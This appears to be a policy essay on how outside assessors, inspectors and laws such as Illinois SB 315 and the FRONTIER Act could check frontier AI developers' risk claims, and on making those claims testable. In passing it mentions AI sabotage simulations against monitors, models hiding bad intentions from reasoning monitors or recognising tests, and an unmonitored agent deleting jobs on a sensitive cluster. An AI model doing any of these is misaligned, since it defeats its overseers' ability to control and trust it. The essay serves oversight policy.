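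Accreditation is worth starting now for narrow jobs such as security testing or biology questions, where an outsider can tell good work from bad. For loss-of-control risk, an accreditation body could confirm that a team is careful and knowledgeable, but not that its risk ratings are right, and it should state this limit on the certificate. Kalkar and colleagues would also require assessors to disclose when no reliable method exists for the question they have been asked. That rule would help people who rely on the report more than another accreditation mark would.

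### Inspecting finished audits

Accreditation mostly concerns an assessor's ability to do the work, while an inspector examines how it handled a particular job under pressure from a close deadline and an impatient client.

The best-known example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and the audit firm has no say in the choice. They usually review only parts of each audit, concentrating on areas where serious errors are more likely, such as revenue.

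The most serious category in the PCAOB's reports covers audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Breaches of other rules, such as those on independence, go in separate parts of the report.

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found this failing in 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

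An auditor can fail to collect enough evidence about accounts that happen to be right, so these findings do not mean that four in ten companies publish false accounts. Most of the findings do not lead the company to correct its accounts. In METR's view, Anthropic's February chapter on automated research similarly reached a correct conclusion without enough evidence. An auditor can also do everything the standards require and still miss a clever fraud.

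The overall deficiency rate doesn't describe the average audit, because inspectors deliberately choose riskier ones. Suppose they review 100 audits, 80 chosen for their risk and 20 at random, and find deficiencies in 36 of the risky audits and 4 of the random ones. The overall rate is 40%, but the random sample suggests that about 20% of all audits are deficient. A body inspecting AI assessments should publish separate rates for those it chose for their risk and those it chose at random.

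Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. A lower rate could mean better audits, easier audits being selected for inspection, or more lenient inspectors. The rate is most useful as a warning that many auditors sign opinions they haven't properly supported, even though they know an inspector may check their work. Investors would have had little way of knowing this without inspections.

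Inspectors can be compromised as well. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB and used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors would review. Its staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors came. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. The PCAOB also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Commission, but the Senate dropped the provision.

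### What an AI inspector could check

An inspector of AI assessments could start with the assessor's file. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to record a plan before testing begins, covering the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need, and to document and justify any later changes. If the assessor also keeps the logs that the International Network recommends, an inspector can check whether the reported scores match the logs, whether anyone dropped a test without saying so, and whether the results support the conclusion. The assessor should hand over a locked copy of the file as soon as it finishes, so that it can't alter the file before an inspection, as KPMG did.

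Kalkar and colleagues propose selecting work for inspection as the PCAOB does, partly at random and partly by targeting, and also inspecting work that is the subject of a credible complaint. An inspector would accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the assessor would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An assessor with serious or repeated failures couldn't take new assignments while the approving body reviewed its status.

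Sampling makes sense for thousands of company audits, but frontier developers undergo only a few major assessments each year, so for now an inspector could review all of them. The inspector would need security clearance and a right to see everything the assessor saw, including what the developer redacted. For METR's acceleration study, such an inspector could have read the evidence that Anthropic withheld and told the public whether "about twice as fast" was a fair reading of it, without revealing the details.

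## What audit laws require and what happens when an assessor is wrong

No American law yet requires an AI developer to let an outsider assess its catastrophic risks. Illinois will be the first state to require this, in 2028. A bill in Congress would go further by licensing assessors and revoking the licences of those whose assessments are wrong.

Laws can require two different kinds of assessment. In a compliance audit, the assessor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether following that framework would keep the risk acceptable. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 90% on a test of dangerous biology, and its new model scores 70%. A compliance auditor confirms the score and passes the developer, but an adequacy assessor has to judge whether a model that scores 70% could already help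 someone make a weapon.

### The rules side by side

California, New York and Illinois regulate almost the same AI companies, but only Illinois requires an audit, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for clients by the law firm Latham & Watkins. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

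| Rules | Who must accept an assessor | Who assesses | Against what standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody | Whoever the developer invites | None | The state gets the developer's own summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Whoever the developer invites | None | No audit report to see |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Developers above both thresholds | A competent third party that the developer hires | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | The public and the state, with redactions |
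| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Qualified independent evaluators that the developer appoints | The risks that the model itself poses | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A competent third party that the developer hires | The developer's own framework | The public and government, with redactions |
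| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed assessor that the developer hires | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department in full, the public with redactions |
| Anthropic's draft (circulated to lawmakers) | Frontier developers | Evaluators who register and vouch for themselves | No government standard | The Commerce Department hears of imminent risks |

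California and New York make large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer could comply by describing very little. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too. It disappeared during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Anyone relying on these laws should read the statutes, because even specialists disagree about them. Latham & Watkins treats the three definitions of catastrophic risk as the same, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts New York's threshold at 100 casualties instead of 50.

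### Illinois checks developers against their own promises

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any important failures, assesses the developer's internal controls and names everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor signs the report.

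The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials have a right to see only the redacted copy. They would learn much more from it than the California official does from a summary, but they couldn't check whether the developer had removed something important.

A compliance audit can find serious problems. If Anthropic's framework had promised biological-weapons filters on every conversation, a careful auditor could have discovered that contractors' conversations had none. But the auditor can only enforce clear promises. The NYU centre quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no developer could break because it doesn't require any action.

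Illinois can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. A company that makes firm promises therefore risks a fine that a competitor with vaguer promises avoids. The fines are also small, since $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the audit rule covers.

The rules on independence leave gaps too. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether Accenture's large business selling Claude-based services would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. The developer also chooses its auditor, and that arrangement produced many false reports in Gujarat.

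The industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the audit requirement premature because there are no certified auditors, agreed methods or standard safety rules. They have a point, since the Act relies on "generally accepted auditing standards" that don't yet exist for frontier AI. The NYU centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that demand for audits will help create the missing expertise. This is a good reply for compliance audits, because checking logs and records against a written promise doesn't require new science. The state could help by publishing guidance on what a proper audit includes, as the centre suggests.

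### Europe requires outside tests, with exceptions

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators look at the model itself, so they can find dangers missing from the developer's framework. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, subject to supervision by the EU's AI Office.

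A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't appoint one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few qualified evaluators are available, so this second exception could excuse many missing tests. The AI Office should ask any developer that uses the exception which evaluators it approached and on what terms.

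The Code gives evaluators one valuable protection that Illinois does not give auditors. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill, H.R. 9925, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need continuing adequacy assessments by a licensed "independent verification organization", which would cover the risks from AI they use internally.

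To get a licence, an organisation would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that developers fix problems, and who would do the work. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

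The bill leaves the details of the independence requirement to regulations, so the requirement could be very strict or nearly meaningless. A strict reading could exclude Transluce, which takes donations from developers' employees. But every licensed assessor would earn fees from the AI developers that hire it, so the Under Secretary would have to allow some dependence on the industry.

After each assessment, the bill sets a timetable:

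1. The assessor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The person in charge certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the assessor was qualified and free of conflicts, and that it followed the regulations.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the assessor what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
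4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, together with the assessor's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted report.

The assessor would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, not the assessor, could then suspend the model.

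Several of these rules would fix weaknesses in current practice. METR gave the companies in its pilot a week to read its draft, but under these rules the government would see the report as soon as the developer did. The report would have to list any important limits on the assessor's access. The Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad, read the full report, and order another assessment to check the findings.

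The bill's main weakness is that developers would choose their own assessors. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because assessors would compete for business. He argues that no developer would want a slow, incompetent or expensive assessor. But a developer may not want a strict one either. King responds that a careless assessor would lose its licence. The system therefore depends on whether the government can recognise careless work.

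The technology industry worries more about secrecy. NetChoice warned that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting developers impose security rules on assessors, as long as the rules are reasonable and narrow.

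### Would assessors report too much?

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry it out.

This defence is fair, because an assessor shouldn't lose its licence when a developer ignores good advice. But it also encourages the assessor to list every possible problem. Suppose the licence is worth $50 million to the assessor, and leaving any one of 100 minor weaknesses out of the report carries a 1% chance of losing it. Each omission then has an expected loss of $500,000, while including the weakness takes only a few paragraphs. The assessor will list all 100, though it expects only one to matter, and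 the official reading the report won't know which one.

The bill limits this somewhat. The recommended fix must be adequate, and the failure must not result from a flaw in the assessor's own work, so a vague warning wouldn't be enough. The assessor also has to say whether the developer's response is sufficient. An assessor that said fixing five problems out of 100 was enough would have trouble blaming the developer later.

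The fear of losing a licence encourages assessors to give too many warnings, but commercial pressure encourages them to give too few, because a developer can replace an assessor that demands 100 expensive fixes. Nothing suggests that these pressures would balance at the right number. The regulations should require assessors to rank the problems they find and say which fixes are essential. This would make it easier to criticise an assessor that called everything essential.

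### Who decides that a model fell short?

The Under Secretary would decide, with advice from expert panels, and would not have to wait for an accident. That is sensible, because assessment is meant to prevent catastrophes. But without an accident, the Under Secretary would usually be replacing the assessor's opinion with another opinion.

The legal standard makes it hard to show that an assessor was wrong. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits over a year, but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, which makes the expected harm $50 billion, but fails if the chance is 2%, which makes it $200 billion. Two careful assessors could easily disagree by that much, and a year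 without a catastrophe wouldn't show which of them was right, because both would have thought that the most likely outcome.

A catastrophe wouldn't show that the assessor was wrong either, because it could still happen even if the chance really was 0.5% and the assessor was right to pass the model. The Under Secretary would probably find it much easier to revoke a licence after a disaster than before one, so under the rule assessors would lose their licences for bad luck as well as bad judgement.

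The Under Secretary could find failures earlier by ordering second assessments and looking for weak evidence, as accounting inspectors do. That work requires expert staff. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said of the earlier draft that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper". The work also requires political independence, but the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. An administration that wanted fewer warnings could threaten strict assessors' licences or leave lenient assessors alone.

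### Who can sue the assessor?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the worst thing that would happen to most assessors is losing their licence. If an assessor held a licence when it did the work, nobody could sue it over losses from a catastrophe, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the assessor's "willful misconduct".

That exception is very narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also couldn't demand the assessor's internal documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An assessor that followed its legal obligations couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

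Suppose an assessor approves a developer's controls without running the tests in its plan, and an AI agent then carries out a cyberattack that costs businesses $2 billion but injures nobody. The businesses couldn't sue the assessor, even if it had lied. The bill forbids assessors from knowingly misrepresenting important facts, but its fines for violating the assessment rules apply only to developers. The assessor could lose its licence, and prosecutors might be able to charge it under other laws against lying to the government.

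The argument for giving assessors some immunity is strong. A single catastrophe could cause far more damage than any nonprofit or specialist firm could pay for. Without protection, the best assessors might refuse the work, or fill their reports with so many disclaimers that nobody could use them. Victims could still sue the developer, which has more money and more control over the risk.

But the bill protects careless assessors as well as honest ones who make mistakes. In the breast-implant case, French judges found TÜV Rheinland negligent, but negligence wouldn't be enough to make an assessor liable under this bill. A better rule would keep the immunity for honest errors but remove it for gross carelessness, such as signing a report without doing the tests it describes. Congress could cap the damages at a few times the assessor's fee. The cap would leave most victims' losses unpaid, but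 the remaining liability would give the assessor a reason to do the work properly.

The immunity also might not cover the yearly compliance auditor, who doesn't need a licence. A specialist hired as a subcontractor would take on all the licensed assessor's duties, but the bill doesn't clearly extend the immunity to subcontractors. Specialists such as METR or SecureBio should settle that question before agreeing to do part of an assessment.

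Under the Illinois Act, fines fall on developers and private citizens can't sue over violations, but the Act doesn't give auditors immunity from ordinary claims such as negligence. American courts have often been reluctant to let people other than the client sue an auditor over a careless opinion, so the client may have a better chance of winning such a claim than a member of the public.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

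The American laws and the FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer.

The FRONTIER Act would probably still apply to Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But many of the duties apply only to frontier models. The developer's framework has to cover those models, and its reports at release describe them. An emergency order from the Secretary must also start from a frontier model, though it then extends to models made by modifying that one or trained largely on its outputs. A very capable model trained independently with 8 × 10^25 operations could fall outside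 all of these rules. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the bill. Kaplan may not have counted operations exactly as the bill does, since the bill includes later fine-tuning, but a very capable model could still fall below the threshold.

The problem will probably get worse as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take a quarter of that in two years. The Under Secretary would have to consider such gains when reviewing the threshold but could only raise it, which is a clear mistake in the bill.

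King wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the threshold as well, and would also cover models that score highly enough on tests of dangerous abilities. He points out that a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to count as very large, so a research company that spent $15 billion before selling anything would avoid the adequacy assessment. He would count a company as very large if it exceeded either limit.

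Those changes would help, but Congress could also apply the rules to every general-purpose model from a company that spends enough on AI. Companies would find it harder to reduce their spending without falling behind, and assessors wouldn't have to argue about how much computing power went into each model. The EU is better placed than the United States because it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it can also designate models below that level.

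### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would also require outside assessments, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

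Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators would vouch for their own competence and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act's licences are meant to reduce this danger.

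An evaluator's warning would also carry less weight. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving it in use.

Hashim does credit the draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. A judge could also protect developers from an official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons, but the FRONTIER Act provides court review too, so this is not an argument for unlicensed evaluators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible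 policies". After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence places even fewer demands on assessors. Six AI companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The pledge includes independent audits but creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no fine. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Until then, a relying party should ask any company that cites the accord for the auditor's name, contract and report.

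### What happens to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act is still far from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

If the bill passed, it could cancel the Illinois audits before they began. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. King describes this as a limit on new state laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. Congress should settle whether the clause covers existing laws before it votes on the bill.

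Developers reasonably complain about answering to several states with different rules. Congress could avoid most of this duplication without overriding Illinois, which already lets a developer follow a federal law instead if the state decides that law is at least equivalent, including on audits. In September, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing that would still let states oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

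If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, it could block the Illinois audits due from January 2028, because its clause on state laws has no delay. The first federal compliance audits could wait until July 2028, and adequacy assessments would come later still. The Under Secretary would have about six months to write the licensing rules. Developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one received its licence, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. If that licence came in March 2028, the first adequacy report might not arrive until September 2029.

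In the meantime, the California official could lose even the short summaries that SB 53 provides, because developers would send them to the Commerce Department instead. The state's attorney general could ask for copies, but the emergency office would have no right to them. Congress should keep each state law in force until the federal assessment that replaces it has started.

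## Stating a risk judgement so that others can check it

Whichever law applies, an AI risk assessment is likely to end with a phrase such as "very low", which no event could prove wrong. Even after a catastrophe, the developer could say that "very low" did not mean zero.

### Four ratings and no scale

Anthropic has rated the risk of its own models acting against people's intentions at least four times. Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and later ratings were "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, "very low, but higher than for" previous models in April, and "low" in August. Readers can tell from these words that the estimate has gone up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

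The August change is particularly hard to interpret. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic raised the rating mainly because of incidents during outside hacking tests, while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Caution after an incident is reasonable, but without a number, nobody can tell whether the February rating was a mistake or the risk grew.

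The same reports also contain claims that could be proved false. In February, Anthropic wrote that an automated supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that AI made for more than 90% of its employees. The supervisor caught 91% of the attacks in one set of 187 simulations. The August report put one monitor's coverage of some internal traffic at 0.2%. An assessor with the logs could check all of these figures. The security blogger found such details far more useful than the ratings.

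### What a checkable claim needs

Suppose that the California official's developer had replaced "very low" with this:

> There is a 0.2% chance that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, AI agents running inside our company will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This assumes that we keep our present monitoring. A panel chosen by the Office of Emergency Services will decide by 30 June 2028 whether such an incident occurred.

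The statement specifies an event and uses its legal definition, so that nobody can argue later about what "catastrophic" meant. It also gives a period. Without one, there would be no date by which to check the prediction, and readers couldn't tell whether 0.2% was the chance per year or per decade. At a steady 0.2% a year, the chance over ten years is about 2%.

It gives a probability, which the official can compare with other estimates, and a condition. Conditions matter because a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If an assessor warns that agents will probably get around the monitoring, and the developer then rebuilds it, the prediction should lapse rather than count as an error. But an assessor could attach so many conditions that every prediction that would have proved wrong lapses instead, so each condition should be something that the developer might realistically change.

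Finally, the statement needs a rule for deciding the outcome that covers who decides, on what evidence, by when, and what happens if the evidence is missing. The security blog describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring covered it. If Anthropic had predicted that no agent would sabotage its systems that year, nobody could have said whether the prediction came true. A rule that counted unexplained damage as sabotage would have settled the question and given the company a reason to keep better records.

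### The developer's statement in eight claims

The official still can't check the developer's judgement from one sentence about catastrophe, because that would mean waiting a year and then most likely learning that nothing happened. The developer could break its judgement into smaller claims, including some about the present. The figures here are invented.

| Claim | Concerns | Who could check it |
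|---|---|---|
| Monitors read at least 95% of the sessions in which agents can change code | Now | An assessor with the logs |
| The monitors missed fewer than 20 of 200 staged sabotage attempts | Now | An assessor who can rerun the test |
| No agent used credentials without permission in the past three months | Now | An assessor could disprove it, but couldn't prove it unless monitoring was complete |
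| There is a 10% chance that the developer will report a serious incident involving internal agents to the state | 2027 | The official, if the developer reports honestly |
| There is a 25% chance that an outside team, given three weeks, will find a way for an agent to switch off its monitor unnoticed | 2027 | The team and whoever may read its findings, if the developer allows the test |
| There is a 40% chance that METR will publish an estimate that one of the developer's models can do month-long software tasks | 2027 | Anyone |
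| There is a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe as the law defines it | 2027 | Most people would hear of the event, but one year can't show whether 0.2% was right |
| Without the safeguards, that chance would be 2% | 2027 | Nobody, because the safeguards will stay on |

The developer's claim about catastrophe matters most to the official but is among the hardest to check. Claims that are easier to check help only if the developer also explains how its estimate of catastrophe depends on them. It might write, "If the monitors read less than 95% of sessions, our estimate rises to at least 1%." Without that explanation, half of those claims could prove false and the developer could still leave its overall rating unchanged.

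A test result in Anthropic's February report shows why this link is needed. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 0.6 as ruling out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, but Anthropic still concluded from other evidence, including its staff survey, that the model wasn't at that level. This could have been correct, since a score above 0.6 means only that the test can't rule the ability out. But readers would have learned more if Anthropic had said beforehand how much such a score would change its rating.

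In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR similarly asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently.

### Does a number give false precision?

Many careful assessors would refuse to write that the chance of an AI catastrophe is "0.2%", because nobody has measured that chance and a figure with a decimal point looks like a measurement. An official might put the figure into a cost-benefit calculation and forget that it was a guess. The assessor might also worry that it will be read out in court.

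These worries are reasonable, but an assessor who writes "very low" is also guessing at a probability, and readers can't tell what it is, as with the answer "unlikely" in Anthropic's staff survey. People who act on a rating have to assume some number, even if they never write it down. An assessor could call both 0.5% and 2% "very low", but in the earlier example of the FRONTIER Act's test, a model passed at one and failed at the other.

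Numbers also help people discover their mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic. If Greenblatt had predicted a "modest" speed-up, people could still be arguing about whether 2 is modest. With numbers, people can also see that the forecast could yet prove nearly right, because METR said that 1.3 wouldn't surprise it.

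An assessor can state a number and also say how uncertain it is. It could write, "Our estimate is 0.2%, but another month of work could move it to anywhere between 0.05% and 1%." Readers can then compare that range with the assessor's later estimates. If these often fall outside the range, the assessor was too sure of itself.

Assessors who still dislike giving a figure for catastrophe could publish numerical limits for their labels, such as "very low" for anything below one in 1,000 per year. This is crude, but an assessor who privately thought the yearly risk was one in 100 could no longer honestly call it "very low". For more ordinary events, such as a reportable incident next year, the objection to giving a number is much weaker, and assessors should give one.

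### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Breaking a judgement into claims also makes it easier to review, because the reviewer can accept some claims and dispute others. In its 2025 review, METR rated each of Anthropic's major claims on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR called a problem "critical" only if it was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion.

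The main conclusion was that Claude Opus 4 contributed very little to catastrophic risk. METR agreed with it, despite finding significant but non-critical problems in both the information and the reasoning.

METR's best criticism concerned Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR asked how complex the tasks had to be, and suggested specifying the length of task that the model couldn't complete while hiding its reasoning, so that a test could contradict the claim. METR only "mostly" agreed, because it also thought that a model might act on a simple bad motive without writing anything about it.

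METR had also sent Anthropic a checklist of specific assumptions to confirm or deny. Several concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing about them. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic might never have found this if METR had asked only a general question about whether the monitoring was reliable.

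In 2026, METR again judged Anthropic's risk ratings separately from the evidence for them. It accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but doubted how much the tests could show if the model recognised them, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but still agreed with the rating, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

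A relying party should not assume that this sort of agreement carries over to the next model. METR's extra evidence was about Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic used the same weak argument for a more capable model, METR might have no extra evidence to make up for the weakness.

### When has a developer crossed a threshold?

METR wrote in November 2026 that the risk was low but that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These statements are consistent, because an early warning is meant to leave time to act before the risk becomes high, but a reader who saw only the word "low" would have missed the warning.

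But "plausible" is as hard to prove wrong as "very low". The wording of Anthropic's thresholds may be partly to blame. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
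2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Honest people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has met the first condition. METR compared recent progress with the pace in one earlier period, but Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher and therefore harder to double. METR's answer also varied widely depending on how it analysed the test scores.

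So it isn't surprising that people reached different answers in the same week. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report replaced simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail is welcome, but a developer that changes a definition should keep reporting against the old one for a while, because otherwise it could avoid crossing a threshold by redefining it.

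A better rule might read: "Anthropic has crossed the threshold if two conditions are met. First, its index of test scores rises at least twice as fast in the year to 31 March 2027 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured by the method in METR's main analysis. Second, two of three named assessors judge that AI caused most of the increase. If Anthropic withholds the scores, the threshold counts as crossed." Critics could fairly object that the index measures only well-specified tasks, and they could do so before anyone knew the result.

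### Committing to a secret prediction

METR also recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform, so that surprises would stand out. A developer may not want competitors to read those predictions, and an assessor may have to withhold a forecast based on evidence that the developer has redacted. If either waits until the outcome is known before publishing, others can't check that it made the prediction beforehand.

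They can solve this with a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The method has four steps:

1. The assessor writes out the full prediction, including the rule for deciding the outcome.
2. It adds a long random string to the end of the text.
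3. It runs the text and the string together through a public hash function such as SHA-256, and publishes the result somewhere with a reliable date that it can't edit later.
4. When the period is over, it publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the hash matches.

In symbols, the assessor publishes

h = SHA-256(prediction + random string).

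The random string prevents others from guessing the prediction and checking the guess against the hash. Suppose the hashed text were only "The chance of a reportable incident in 2027 is 10%." A competitor who guessed the wording could hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and find the match in less than a second. With a random string of 256 bits, the competitor would also have to try up to 2^256 possible strings for each version, which no computer could do.

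The hash also stops the assessor from later altering the judgement it committed to. To change 10% to 40%, it would need to find a different text and string with the same hash, and nobody has publicly shown a way to do this for SHA-256.

But an assessor can still cheat by making many predictions and revealing only the correct ones. Suppose it wants to look as if it foresaw five yes-or-no events. There are 2^5 = 32 possible combinations of outcomes, so it secretly commits to all 32. A year later it reveals the one that came true, with a genuine hash and a correct date, and never mentions the other 31.

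The assessor can prevent this by numbering every commitment, publishing them all in one list, and promising to reveal every one by a stated date. Readers who had been shown one prediction would then see 32 entries in the list and ask about the other 31. They should count as wrong any prediction that the assessor fails to reveal. The contract should name the list, so that the assessor can't keep a second one elsewhere. A third party should hold sealed copies in case the assessor loses a random string or refuses to reveal an embarrassing prediction. An assessor could still fill the list with easy predictions, so whoever scores its record has to take difficulty into account.

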